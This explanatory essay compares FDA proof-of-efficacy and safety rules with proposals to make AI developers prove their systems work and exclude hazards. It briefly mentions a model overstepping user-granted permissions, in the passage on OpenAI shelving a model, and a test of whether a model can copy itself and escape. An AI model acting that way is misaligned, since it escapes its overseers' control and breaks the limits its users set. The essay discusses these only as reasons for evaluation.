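# Proof of Efficacy and Exclusion of Hazards as Burdens on AI Developers

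## What it means to place a burden of proof on a product's maker

A burden of proof on a product's maker is a duty to supply evidence about the product and to bear the consequence if that evidence falls short. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Since Congress amended the drug law in 1962, the company has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe, according to a Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. Researchers, executives and officials have called for a similar rule for artificial intelligence, often calling it "an FDA for AI".

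People who want to place a burden of proof on AI developers can mean that developers must prove that a system works, that it is not dangerous, or both. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak argue in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, that regulators need proof of efficacy because without it they cannot weigh a system's benefits against its risks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made three proposals to a Senate subcommittee in 2023: an agency to license powerful AI systems, a set of safety tests, and independent audits. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, all three concern safety rather than efficacy.

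More recent calls have also asked for safety. In October 2026, the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hinton wants companies to satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before they release it, and that he noted drug makers spend about a billion dollars on convincing the FDA. When the White House was debating the vetting of AI models in May 2026, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of models "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Enterprise DNA. But the FDA also requires evidence that a drug works, and much of the billion dollars goes on trials that test this.

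### The five parts of a burden

Any such burden can be divided into five parts: who bears it, what claim they must show, how strong the evidence must be (the standard), when in the product's life they must show it, and what happens to the product if the evidence is missing or inconclusive (the default). For example, the FDA had to settle all five for antibacterial soap in its *Safety and Effectiveness of Consumer Antiseptics* (2016), a rule that covered more than 700 hand and body washes for everyday use by the public.

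The makers bore the burden of proof, so the FDA did not have to show that the soaps were useless or harmful. Anyone who wanted to keep an ingredient on the market had to submit data. For each of the 19 active ingredients in the rule, including the widely used triclosan, the agency received either no new data or too little.

Makers of antibacterial soap had to show that people who wash with it get fewer infections than people who wash with plain soap and water. They also had to show that daily use over many years is safe.

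Most of the dispute was about the standard. A 1994 draft had required only a drop in the number of bacteria on the skin, which a laboratory can measure in a simulated hand wash. In 2005 an advisory committee told the FDA that no clinical data linked such a drop to fewer infections, and recommended studies that count infections. The agency proposed this stricter standard in 2013. By then it had evidence that the body absorbs more of these chemicals than scientists once thought, along with new concerns about hormones and bacterial resistance, and it reasoned that a product with possible risks needs a real benefit to weigh against them. Several commenters objected that infection studies were not feasible, that nobody had confirmed the resistance risk, and that simulation tests had been good enough for earlier approvals. The FDA kept its position because a bacterial count is a surrogate, a measurement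 that stands in for the outcome people care about, and nobody had validated this one.

Makers of antibacterial soap faced the burden unusually late. Makers of new drugs and high-risk medical devices face it before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute of how FDA methods might carry over to AI, describes two "approval gates" for these products, one before a company may test the product on people and another before it may sell it. The soaps were instead reviewed with other non-prescription drugs already on the US market by May 1972. The FDA published its first notice on them in 1974 and its final rule in 2016, and shops kept selling antibacterial soap in the meantime.

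The last element is the default, which is what happens when a maker does not meet the burden. Makers had one year to reformulate their products, withdraw them or win approval for them as new drugs. The FDA estimated the one-time cost of relabelling and reformulation at between $106 million and $403 million, and said that it lacked the data to put a money value on the health benefits. It had found the evidence insufficient on both benefit and safety, but had not found that triclosan soap harms people. While a review is under way, the agency sorts ingredients into those that experts recognize as safe and effective, those that they do not, and those with too little data to tell. Only the first two groups remain in the final rule, so an ingredient that nobody has tested properly is treated the same as one that has failed its tests.

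Three other ingredients, including benzalkonium chloride, also had gaps in their evidence. Companies asked for time to run the missing studies, and the FDA postponed its decision on all three. The evidence was inconclusive for all 22 ingredients. Only the default differed, so 19 came off the shelves and three stayed.

Defaults also affect how hard companies try to meet a burden. A drug maker cannot sell a drug without approval, whereas large technology firms, according to the AI Now Institute, treat regulatory fines as a routine annual expense. A burden can also lack one of its parts, and opponents of drug-style approval for AI have used this in their arguments. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that under the US government's present evaluations nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release, meaning that the burden has no stated standard. *An FDA for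 AI Would Make America Less Safe* similarly argues that the demand for a model to be "proven safe" is comforting only until someone asks what it means. Both objections are fair as far as they go, but a regulator could answer them by stating the standard.

### Efficacy, effectiveness, safety and fitness for purpose

Efficacy means producing the claimed benefit under test conditions. Effectiveness, the word in the drug statute, also covers benefit in ordinary use. *Tempering implementation optimism*, a paper on health research, matches efficacy with the question "can it work?" and effectiveness with "does it work in practice?" To test efficacy, researchers pick participants carefully, fix the dose and supervise closely. When they test effectiveness, they accept ordinary patients, who have other illnesses, varied habits and only the usual medical attention. Results tend to be worse in ordinary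 use, and *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* calls the lost benefit the "implementation gap".

US regulations for non-prescription drugs, set out in the eCFR's *Procedures for classifying OTC drugs as generally recognized as safe and effective*, define effectiveness as a reasonable expectation that a significant proportion of the target population will get "clinically significant relief of the type claimed" when they follow adequate directions. The definition is about ordinary users, but the proof normally consists of controlled clinical investigations. In practice, regulators infer effectiveness largely from evidence of efficacy and use market experience to corroborate it.

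The same regulation defines safety as a low incidence of adverse reactions when people use the drug as directed and a low potential for harm from abuse once the drug is widely available. Officials must also consider the ratio of benefit to risk, so the amount of harm they will accept depends on how much good the drug does.

A product is fit for purpose if it works well enough for the use it is sold for or put to. The same product can be fit for one use and unfit for another, which is why the FDA judged home, hospital and food-industry washes separately. People at home are mostly healthy and their risk of infection is fairly low. Hospital patients catch infections more easily, and food handlers have grease on their hands. The evidence required also differs. The FDA did not ask for studies that count infections when it judged hospital antiseptics, because ethical concerns and limits on study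 design rule out such studies.

A product can have any of these properties and lack others. A sugar pill is safe but has no efficacy. Thalidomide, which its German maker put on sale in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness, had efficacy in making people sleep but was not safe. At least 10,000 children suffered severe physical defects because their mothers took it, according to Javorsky in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. A drug has efficacy without effectiveness if it helps only those patients whom trial staff remind to take it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* warns of the same problem in software, where a system that performs well in a controlled environment may fail once people deploy it. Antibacterial soap gets hands clean, so it is fit for washing them, even though its makers never proved that it prevents more infections than plain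 soap or that decades of daily use are safe.

### The two claims

An efficacy claim says that a product gives benefit B, in use U, to population P. For the soap, B was fewer infections than with plain soap, U was washing with water at home or in public places, and P was the general population. For an AI system, the claim might be that a program for reading chest X-rays helps doctors find more early tumours than they find alone (B), when used as a second reader in a screening clinic (U), among adults who smoke (P). Evidence for one combination may not apply to another, because the same program might do badly in an emergency room or on children. The claim is about the population as a whole, so it can be true even if many individuals don't benefit.

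Developers of general-purpose AI seldom specify U, B and P. The AI Now Institute notes that they are much less likely than drug makers to make specific, easily testable claims. Javorsky complains that they release their systems with vague promises to cure cancer or eradicate poverty some day. Those promises include a very large B but no U or P.

A hazard-exclusion claim is a claim that nobody can cause a given harm by using the product, whatever route they take. It covers people who ignore the directions as well as people who intend the harm. The routes include trick questions, removing safeguards, further training and combining the product with other tools. The claim is false if even one person can cause the harm by any route.

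This is much more than drug regulators mean by safety. Their definition mainly covers side effects in people who follow the label. Its clause on abuse comes closest to hazard exclusion, but requires only a low potential for harm. The FDA never required soap makers to show that no one could injure anyone with soap. Even advocates of strict rules for AI do not demand that developers exclude every harm. Javorsky accepts that a risk-free system is unlikely and wants society to decide which risks matter most, and therefore which harms to substitute for H.

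Hazard-exclusion claims mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text or manipulating images, and other companies can build products on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls such models "foundation models" and points out that a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. The set of frontier models keeps changing, and newer models have long since overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4, the institute's main example in December 2023.

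A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Testers give the model a task related to the harm and record how far it gets. In his Senate testimony, reprinted by the AI Now Institute, Altman gave the example of checking whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". The US government's own tests of unreleased models, announced in 2026, look for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, among others, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Unlike on an ordinary test, a high score is a warning to the developer. Failure is reassuring, but it shows only that these testers did not get the model to do this task with the methods they tried.

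### Who asks for which proof

The demand for efficacy comes mostly from researchers who study systems that fail in places like hospitals, courts and benefit offices. The AI Now Institute, for example, argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether the systems work. It adds that the user of an AI system is often not the person most affected by it. Employers, police forces, hospitals and banks use AI on people who may not know about it and may have no means of redress. A patient can stop taking a useless pill, but someone who loses benefits because of a faulty program did not choose the program and cannot switch to a better one.

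The demand to rule out hazards comes mostly from researchers and laboratories worried about catastrophe. Markus Anderljung and colleagues raised the option of requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval suits frontier AI particularly well because developers all build their models in much the same sequence of steps, and a regulator could place checkpoints along that sequence.

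Many people are concerned about both efficacy and hazards. Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to prove that frontier systems are safe and also compares the industry's promises to snake oil. Her institute is a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries about models that confidently give false information, which might lead someone to take the wrong medicine, and about models that assist cybercrime or create biosecurity risks. It would place the burden on developers by requiring approval before sale. Some faults affect both efficacy and safety. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within the permissions they had given it. A model that oversteps its permissions works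 poorly as an assistant, and it is also dangerous if those permissions protect something important.

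## Proof of efficacy in US drug law since 1962

American drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938 and evidence of efficacy since 1962. Before 1938 they could sell a medicine without testing it, and the government had to prove that something was wrong with it.

### The 1938 law

Under a 1912 amendment, to stop a false claim about what a medicine could cure, officials had to show that the seller meant to defraud people. Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, describes the case of Banbar, a "cure" for diabetes that contained milk sugar and the horsetail plant. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized it in the mid-1930s, the owner produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found that the owner had not intended to cheat anyone,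 and Banbar stayed on sale until Congress replaced the law.

It did so after a mass poisoning in 1937, when a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none.

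The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 moved the burden of proving safety to drug makers. Anyone who wanted to sell a new drug had to file an application with "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that it was safe when used as the label directed. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the application took effect by default and the company could start selling.

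The company also did not have to show that the drug worked. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, for example, applied to sell Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA told the firm that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify these claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for miscarriage. But the FDA let the application take effect in 1953 because the 1938 Act allowed it to judge a new drug on safety alone, according to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

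### Kefauver's hearings and thalidomide

The demand for proof of efficacy grew out of an argument about prices. In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired a subcommittee on monopoly, opened hearings on the drug industry's large markups. The industry defended its prices by citing the cost of research. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said the companies "stepped right into the bear trap" with this defence, because it made people ask what the research consisted of. He said a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one of them would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine.

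Other witnesses made the same point. A former medical director of Squibb agreed that most research projects fail, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures". Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". FDA historian John Swann recalls in an interview for the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a former executive criticized misleading advertisements and added that, even worse, some of the products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that included stronger FDA controls over drug research. The industry, the American Medical Association (AMA) and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

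The thalidomide disaster revived the bill. The William S. Merrell Company had applied in September 1960 to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA only weeks earlier, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended. In early 1961 she learned of a report in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because she had studied how drugs cross the placenta during the Second World War. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced a wave of severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide, and the company withdrew its application in March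 1962.

The American press paid little attention until Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's role to the Washington Post, which ran it on the front page in July. Both houses of Congress passed the amendments unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

Congress passed the efficacy requirement after a safety disaster, although the existing safety review had already kept thalidomide off the US market. Proof of efficacy would not have stopped the drug, which worked well as a sedative. Lasagna had testified for reform, but *Regulation and Drug Development*, his critical 1970s study with Wardell, argues that none of the new requirements would have prevented such a tragedy.

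Merrell gave thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors as an experimental drug, and they passed it on to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, more than 600 of them pregnant. Many patients did not know it was experimental. Swann attributes about 10 of the 17 American births with thalidomide defects to this distribution and the rest to pills that parents brought from abroad. The 1962 law required patients' informed consent and gave the FDA more control over such testing. It also ended the 60-day rule, under which thalidomide could have gone on sale if a less stubborn reviewer had not acted within 60 days.

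### What the amendments changed

The Kefauver-Harris amendments left the burden with the makers and kept it before sale, but they changed the claim, the standard and the default.

| Part of the burden | 1938 Act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | The maker | The maker |
| Claim | The drug is safe when used as labelled | The drug is safe and has the effect that the label claims |
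| Standard | Adequate tests of safety by all reasonably applicable methods | The same for safety, plus "substantial evidence" of effectiveness |
| When | Before sale, though the FDA can suspend a drug that proves unsafe | Before sale, though the FDA must withdraw a drug if new information leaves its effectiveness without substantial evidence |
| Default | The maker may sell unless the FDA objects in time | The maker may not sell until the FDA approves |

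Section 355(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by experts with the training and experience to evaluate the drug. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its maker claims when used as the label directs.

This test is modest in some respects. A former FDA chief counsel placed substantial evidence between a "scintilla", or trace, and a "preponderance", which is enough to make a claim more likely true than false. Experts need only be able to responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect, so some may disagree. The drug doesn't have to be better than those already on sale. The maker also chooses the claim it must prove, because it writes the proposed label.

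The law is strict because of the kind of evidence it requires. Junod traces the words "adequate and well-controlled" to a last-minute compromise that the industry accepted without seeing its importance. A government lawyer saw it immediately and remarked that the language "gives us all kinds of power". A thousand letters from satisfied doctors could easily amount to more than a scintilla of evidence, but they could not support an approval under the new law because they are not a controlled investigation.

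The FDA, not Congress, defined what made a study well controlled, in a regulation it issued in 1969 and reissued in 1970 after a court found fault with the procedure. Under the present version, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the purpose is to distinguish the effect of a drug from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". The doctor whose eight patients all got along fine could not have made that distinction, because the patients might have recovered anyway, felt better because they expected to, or told him what he hoped to hear.

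The 1970 regulation dealt with each problem by requiring a plan with stated objectives, a comparison group, and steps to reduce bias among patients, observers and analysts. Researchers had to choose suitable subjects and assign them to groups that were alike in age, sex, severity of disease and use of other drugs. They could compare the new drug with no treatment, a placebo, a treatment already known to work, or the past record of similar patients. Past records were meant for cases such as acute leukaemia in children, where doctors could predict the outcome without the drug with confidence. Studies without controls could support a claim but not establish it on their own, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports. The agency could waive any criterion that did not reasonably apply to a particular study.

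### The review of older drugs and the Hynson case

The amendments also applied to drugs already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect on safety alone, and some 4,000 of these drugs were still on the market. Congress gave their makers two years to produce substantial evidence of effectiveness. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs, and the academy set up 30 panels of experts. The panels considered evidence from the makers, the FDA and the scientific literature, as well as their own experience, and gave each claim one of six ratings, such as "effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective". One rating was for combination pills when there was no good reason to think every ingredient contributed.

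The panels judged about 16,500 claims and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for every use their makers claimed. The FDA later removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations from the market.

The 70 percent figure does not mean that 70 percent of the claims were false. Few studies from before 1962 could have met a standard introduced later, and some of the drugs may well have worked. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972 and became one of its senior drug officials, described most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief" and said they often had no written plan. After two decades in which the FDA approved drugs on safety alone, neither doctors nor the agency had good evidence for most of the claims on drug labels.

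Removing the drugs was harder than rating them, because a maker could request a formal hearing before the FDA withdrew its approval. Applications typically filled about 30 volumes. Companies also sold thousands of "me-too" drugs, which were copies or near-copies, relying on someone else's application. To avoid years of hearings, the FDA ruled that a company could have one only if it first offered some evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. By the end of 1971, the agency had disposed of dozens of hearing requests without granting any.

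Hynson challenged this procedure after the panel rejected its claims for Lutrexin. It had sent the FDA a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later some further data. The FDA refused Hynson a hearing and withdrew the drug's approval. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's general approach. Justice Douglas wrote that Congress had been concerned that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". The FDA could therefore demand controlled studies and deny a hearing to a company that had none.

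A drug that experts generally recognized as safe and effective did not count as "new" and needed no approval. Hynson argued that doctors' testimony could establish this recognition, but the Court held that such recognition required at least substantial evidence. Otherwise, a company could have kept an unproven drug on sale by finding enough doctors to vouch for it. The FDA could also cover a drug and all its copies in one order, since separate court cases would let rival companies keep selling their versions for months.

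Hynson nevertheless won its hearing. A majority of the justices thought the company had submitted enough evidence to deserve one, although they disagreed about how good that evidence was. The Court also warned that summarily refusing a hearing is appropriate only when the rule being applied is precise. An official can easily see whether a study report includes a statistical analysis, but must judge whether its subjects were "suitable," and a company may be entitled to argue about that.

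### Whether a drug can be safe without being effective

Even before 1962, FDA officials sometimes refused drugs because they did not work, reasoning that risk is acceptable only in return for a benefit. Ralph Smith of the FDA's Bureau of Medicine said in the 1950s that a drug is unsafe if its potential to kill or injure is not offset by "the possibility of therapeutic benefit". Justice Thurgood Marshall cited the statement in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), in which terminally ill cancer patients sought access to laetrile, an unproven remedy made from apricot kernels. The agency still reasons this way. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, states that because all drugs have adverse effects, judging safety means asking whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

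The argument is convincing for a toxic cancer drug. Suppose a drug kills 3 of every 100 patients who take it but saves 20 who would have died of cancer. Most doctors would call it safe enough to use, because 17 more patients survive than would have without it. A drug that killed 3 and saved nobody would have the same record of side effects, so a regulator who saw only that record could not tell the two drugs apart.

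This argument is harder to apply to a harmless pill that does nothing. There is no risk for a benefit to offset, so on this argument alone the pill is safe and the FDA would have no reason to refuse it. One answer is to count the loss of effective treatment as a risk. Banbar's ingredients may have been harmless, but diabetics who took it in place of insulin died. Before 1962, FDA officials applied the argument mainly to worthless treatments for serious diseases such as cancer and diabetes.

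That answer fails when the illness is mild or no better treatment exists. Someone who takes a useless pill for a cold loses only the price of the pill. Smith's version of the argument also requires only a possible benefit, a much lower standard than substantial evidence. The 1962 law requires full proof for every new drug, even a cold pill, so it needs another justification. The most likely one is that people should not have to pay for untested claims, which is close to Kefauver's original complaint about prices and advertising.

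Safety and effectiveness remain separate findings in the statute. The FDA must refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness even if it is harmless, and must refuse an effective drug if tests do not show that it is safe.

### Drug lag and the case for safety-only approval

Critics of the 1962 law argue that it harms patients by keeping good drugs from them. Wardell and Lasagna compared the introduction of new drugs in Britain and the United States and described a "drug lag" in which many useful medicines reached British patients first. Officials have more reason to fear approving too many drugs than too few, because patients injured by a bad drug are visible, but nobody can name those who died waiting for a good one.

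Wardell and Lasagna also thought that some of the testing had an impossible aim. In ordinary toxicity tests, researchers expect harm at high doses and measure how far these are from the useful dose. But in tests for cancer and birth defects, many people seemed to want proof that a drug carried no risk at all, which no experiment could supply. Wardell and Lasagna would have accepted evidence that harm was unlikely in ordinary use.

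The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year afterwards. They introduced about 16. Peltzman then looked for an offsetting benefit. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and sales of new drugs would have held up better after 1962 than before. He saw little sign of this. He concluded that, on balance, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

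In 1973 the California delegation to the AMA proposed that the association seek to repeal the 1962 amendments and transfer drug matters to nongovernmental bodies, but the association adopted much weaker resolutions. The idea of approving drugs on safety alone has survived. In 2014 Jim O'Neill, an investor who became US deputy health secretary in 2025, proposed that the FDA approve drugs once their makers had shown they were safe and leave proof of efficacy until after they were on sale.

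The weakest part of Peltzman's case is his measure of benefit, which assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. The academy's panels had just found that most claims for drugs that doctors were prescribing lacked good evidence. If doctors could not tell, steady sales would be weak evidence that the older drugs worked. His count of missing drugs is harder to dismiss, but the amendments were probably not the only cause of the shortfall. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), found that the number of new drugs per research dollar also fell in Britain over the 1960s, though by considerably less than in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused part of the American fall.

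The lag has since disappeared or reversed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that the FDA reviewed applications faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. Almost two thirds of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe came out first in the United States. The United States required proof of efficacy throughout, so other causes, such as a shortage of staff, must explain much of the earlier delay. However, faster review doesn't help with drugs that companies never develop because the trials cost too much.

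Late-stage trial failures are also evidence of what safety-only approval would let through. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Trials and Publication of Trial Results*, followed 640 new drugs that had passed earlier trials for side effects and reached the last stage of testing. More than half failed, 195 of them because they did not work well enough and 59 because of safety concerns. Under safety-only approval, companies could have sold many of the 195, and patients would have had no reliable way to tell them from the drugs that worked.

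Dropping the efficacy requirement might also save less than opponents of the requirement expect. According to the FDA's draft guidance, a trial large enough to show effectiveness may still be too small or too short to show safety, in which case the company needs a larger or an additional trial. Companies would still have to run large trials to find rare side effects, and those trials would already include most of the expense of learning whether the drug works.

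### How many trials the FDA expects

For decades the FDA normally expected at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, because a useless drug is much less likely to succeed by luck twice than once. Since 1997 the statute has allowed the agency to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", and this exception gradually became common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

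In February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, one of the agency's most senior officials, announced that the FDA would normally expect one pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval rests, plus confirmatory evidence for new drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They argued that two trials made sense when developers were testing substances whose workings nobody understood, but that researchers can now often show how a drug acts on its target and whether it changes the course of the disease in the body. They put the cost of a single pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

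Critics feared weaker standards. Prasad and Makary replied that even four trials will mislead if they all compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, and that reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two. They are right about badly designed trials, but a single well-designed trial can still succeed by chance, which closer reading will not reveal. The two officials kept the right to ask for a second trial, for instance if a drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial measures only a short-term outcome.

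Richard Pazdur, who had spent 26 years at the FDA, became head of its drug center in November 2025 and left before the end of the year over disagreements with Makary about requiring fewer trials, according to BioSpace's *It’s Official*. Former senior officials also objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

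The draft guidance of June 2026 is more cautious than the announcement. Under the draft, a company with one trial should have either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" result. Strong confirmatory evidence usually means data from related controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug at another stage of the same cancer. A highly persuasive trial enrols a broad range of patients, measures an outcome as serious as death or irreversible illness, loses track of few participants, and gives similar results across subgroups. If such a trial shows a large drop in deaths, a second one may be unethical, because half the patients would go without the drug.

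The draft also allows the statistical threshold to vary. Companies usually have to show that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as favourable by chance no more than 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA may accept a weaker result for a rare and deadly disease that has no other treatments, and it may demand a stronger one if there was little prior reason to think the drug would work. The legal standard is the same in every case, so nearly all the flexibility comes from what officials count as substantial evidence.

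Accelerated approval, which the FDA formally introduced in 1992 after patients with AIDS pressed for earlier access to drugs, relaxes the burden in another way. A company may rely on a surrogate, such as a count of immune cells or the shrinking of a tumour, if it is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a further study after the drug is on sale. For ordinary approval, a surrogate must be validated, meaning researchers have already established that it predicts the benefit.

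Drugs on the accelerated route still need substantial evidence of effectiveness, as the FDA insists, but that evidence supports a different claim. The company may prove, for example, that its drug shrinks tumours, while proof that patients live longer comes later or not at all. Prasad and Makary describe a case in which approval on such evidence worked very well. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and national death rates from the disease later fell sharply.

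The FDA also accepts surrogates outside the accelerated route. It approved the first statin in 1987 because the drug lowered cholesterol, before anyone had shown that it prevented heart attacks. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. The June 2026 draft states a preference for direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft treats surrogates as an alternative. If the final version keeps that preference, companies may need fewer trials than before but have to measure more in each.

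## The case for making AI developers show that their systems work

Before 1962, American doctors prescribed thousands of medicines without good evidence that they worked. Some researchers believe that police forces, hospitals and governments now buy AI systems with similarly little evidence. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that many AI systems in use do not work, and that AI policymakers tend not to ask whether they do.

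The functionality assumption is the habit of taking for granted that an AI system works. One review of AI ethics guidelines found that few of them mentioned that a system might not work as advertised. Audits of hiring software mostly check the four-fifths rule, which requires each protected group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Auditors rarely check whether the software picks people who can do the job, so software that chose applicants at random would normally pass.

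Critics of AI, too, often assume that it works. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", criticism that accepts the sellers' claims in order to warn about them. One example is the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose method of scoring voters' personalities turned out to be barely better than chance. Raji and colleagues think policymakers should settle whether a product works before they discuss anything else about it, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

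### Four kinds of failure

Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 AI controversies that journalism professionals had compiled. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, sorted them by cause, and identified four kinds of failure.

Some AI systems are built for impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on a system that they said could predict from a face, "with no racial bias", whether someone was a criminal. Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between faces and criminality is bias in whom society labels a criminal. Better engineering could not have made the system work, because a photograph of a face does not contain the information needed for the prediction.

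Engineering failures come from bad design, careless building or missing safety features. In 2014 the BBC revealed that some international students in Britain were paying or persuading other people to sit their English exams. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for the stand-ins. Of 58,459 tests, it classed 58 percent as "invalid" and 39 percent as "questionable", leaving 3 percent above suspicion. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, had no staff who could check these results and did not ask an outside expert at that stage, but it began cancelling the visas of students with "invalid" tests.

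Experts for the two sides later put the error rate at between 1 and 30 percent. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 tests ruled invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 were wrongly flagged. Some 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them won by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues think the software was designed to favour catching cheats over protecting honest students, although they could not confirm how the developers had tuned it. The wide range of estimates suggests that nobody had measured the error rate properly before officials acted on the results.

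Deployment failures appear only when a system meets conditions its developers did not prepare it for. For instance, a language model in Google's search engine could not handle the word "not". When someone searched for what to do during a seizure, it displayed a list of things not to do.

The last kind, communication failures, happens when sellers mislead buyers about what a system can do. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon answered that police should accept a match only if the software is at least 95 or 99 percent confident. But the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, and its advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read. At least one police customer said it had not known about the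 advice.

Raji and colleagues looked only at failures, so their collection cannot show what share of AI systems fail. They also admit that they have no precise definition of a working system. A system could be defined as working if it is fit for its intended use, but that use may be impossible. It could instead be required to live up to the seller's claims, but the seller may promise too little to solve the buyer's problem. Any law that made developers prove their systems work would face the same difficulty, because it would have to specify who writes the claim that a system must meet.

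They see a partial remedy in existing laws, such as consumer protection laws, because a product that does not work is a familiar legal problem. They also argue that adequate testing and honest communication of the results should be a minimum requirement before anyone deploys an AI system on a mass scale.

### The AI Now Institute's argument from trade-offs

In its 2024 report on the FDA, the AI Now Institute cites this work and argues that regulators cannot weigh a system's risks against its benefits without evidence of those benefits. The institute therefore wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses, how it works and what good it does. It adds that "good" should include benefits to society, not only profit or growth.

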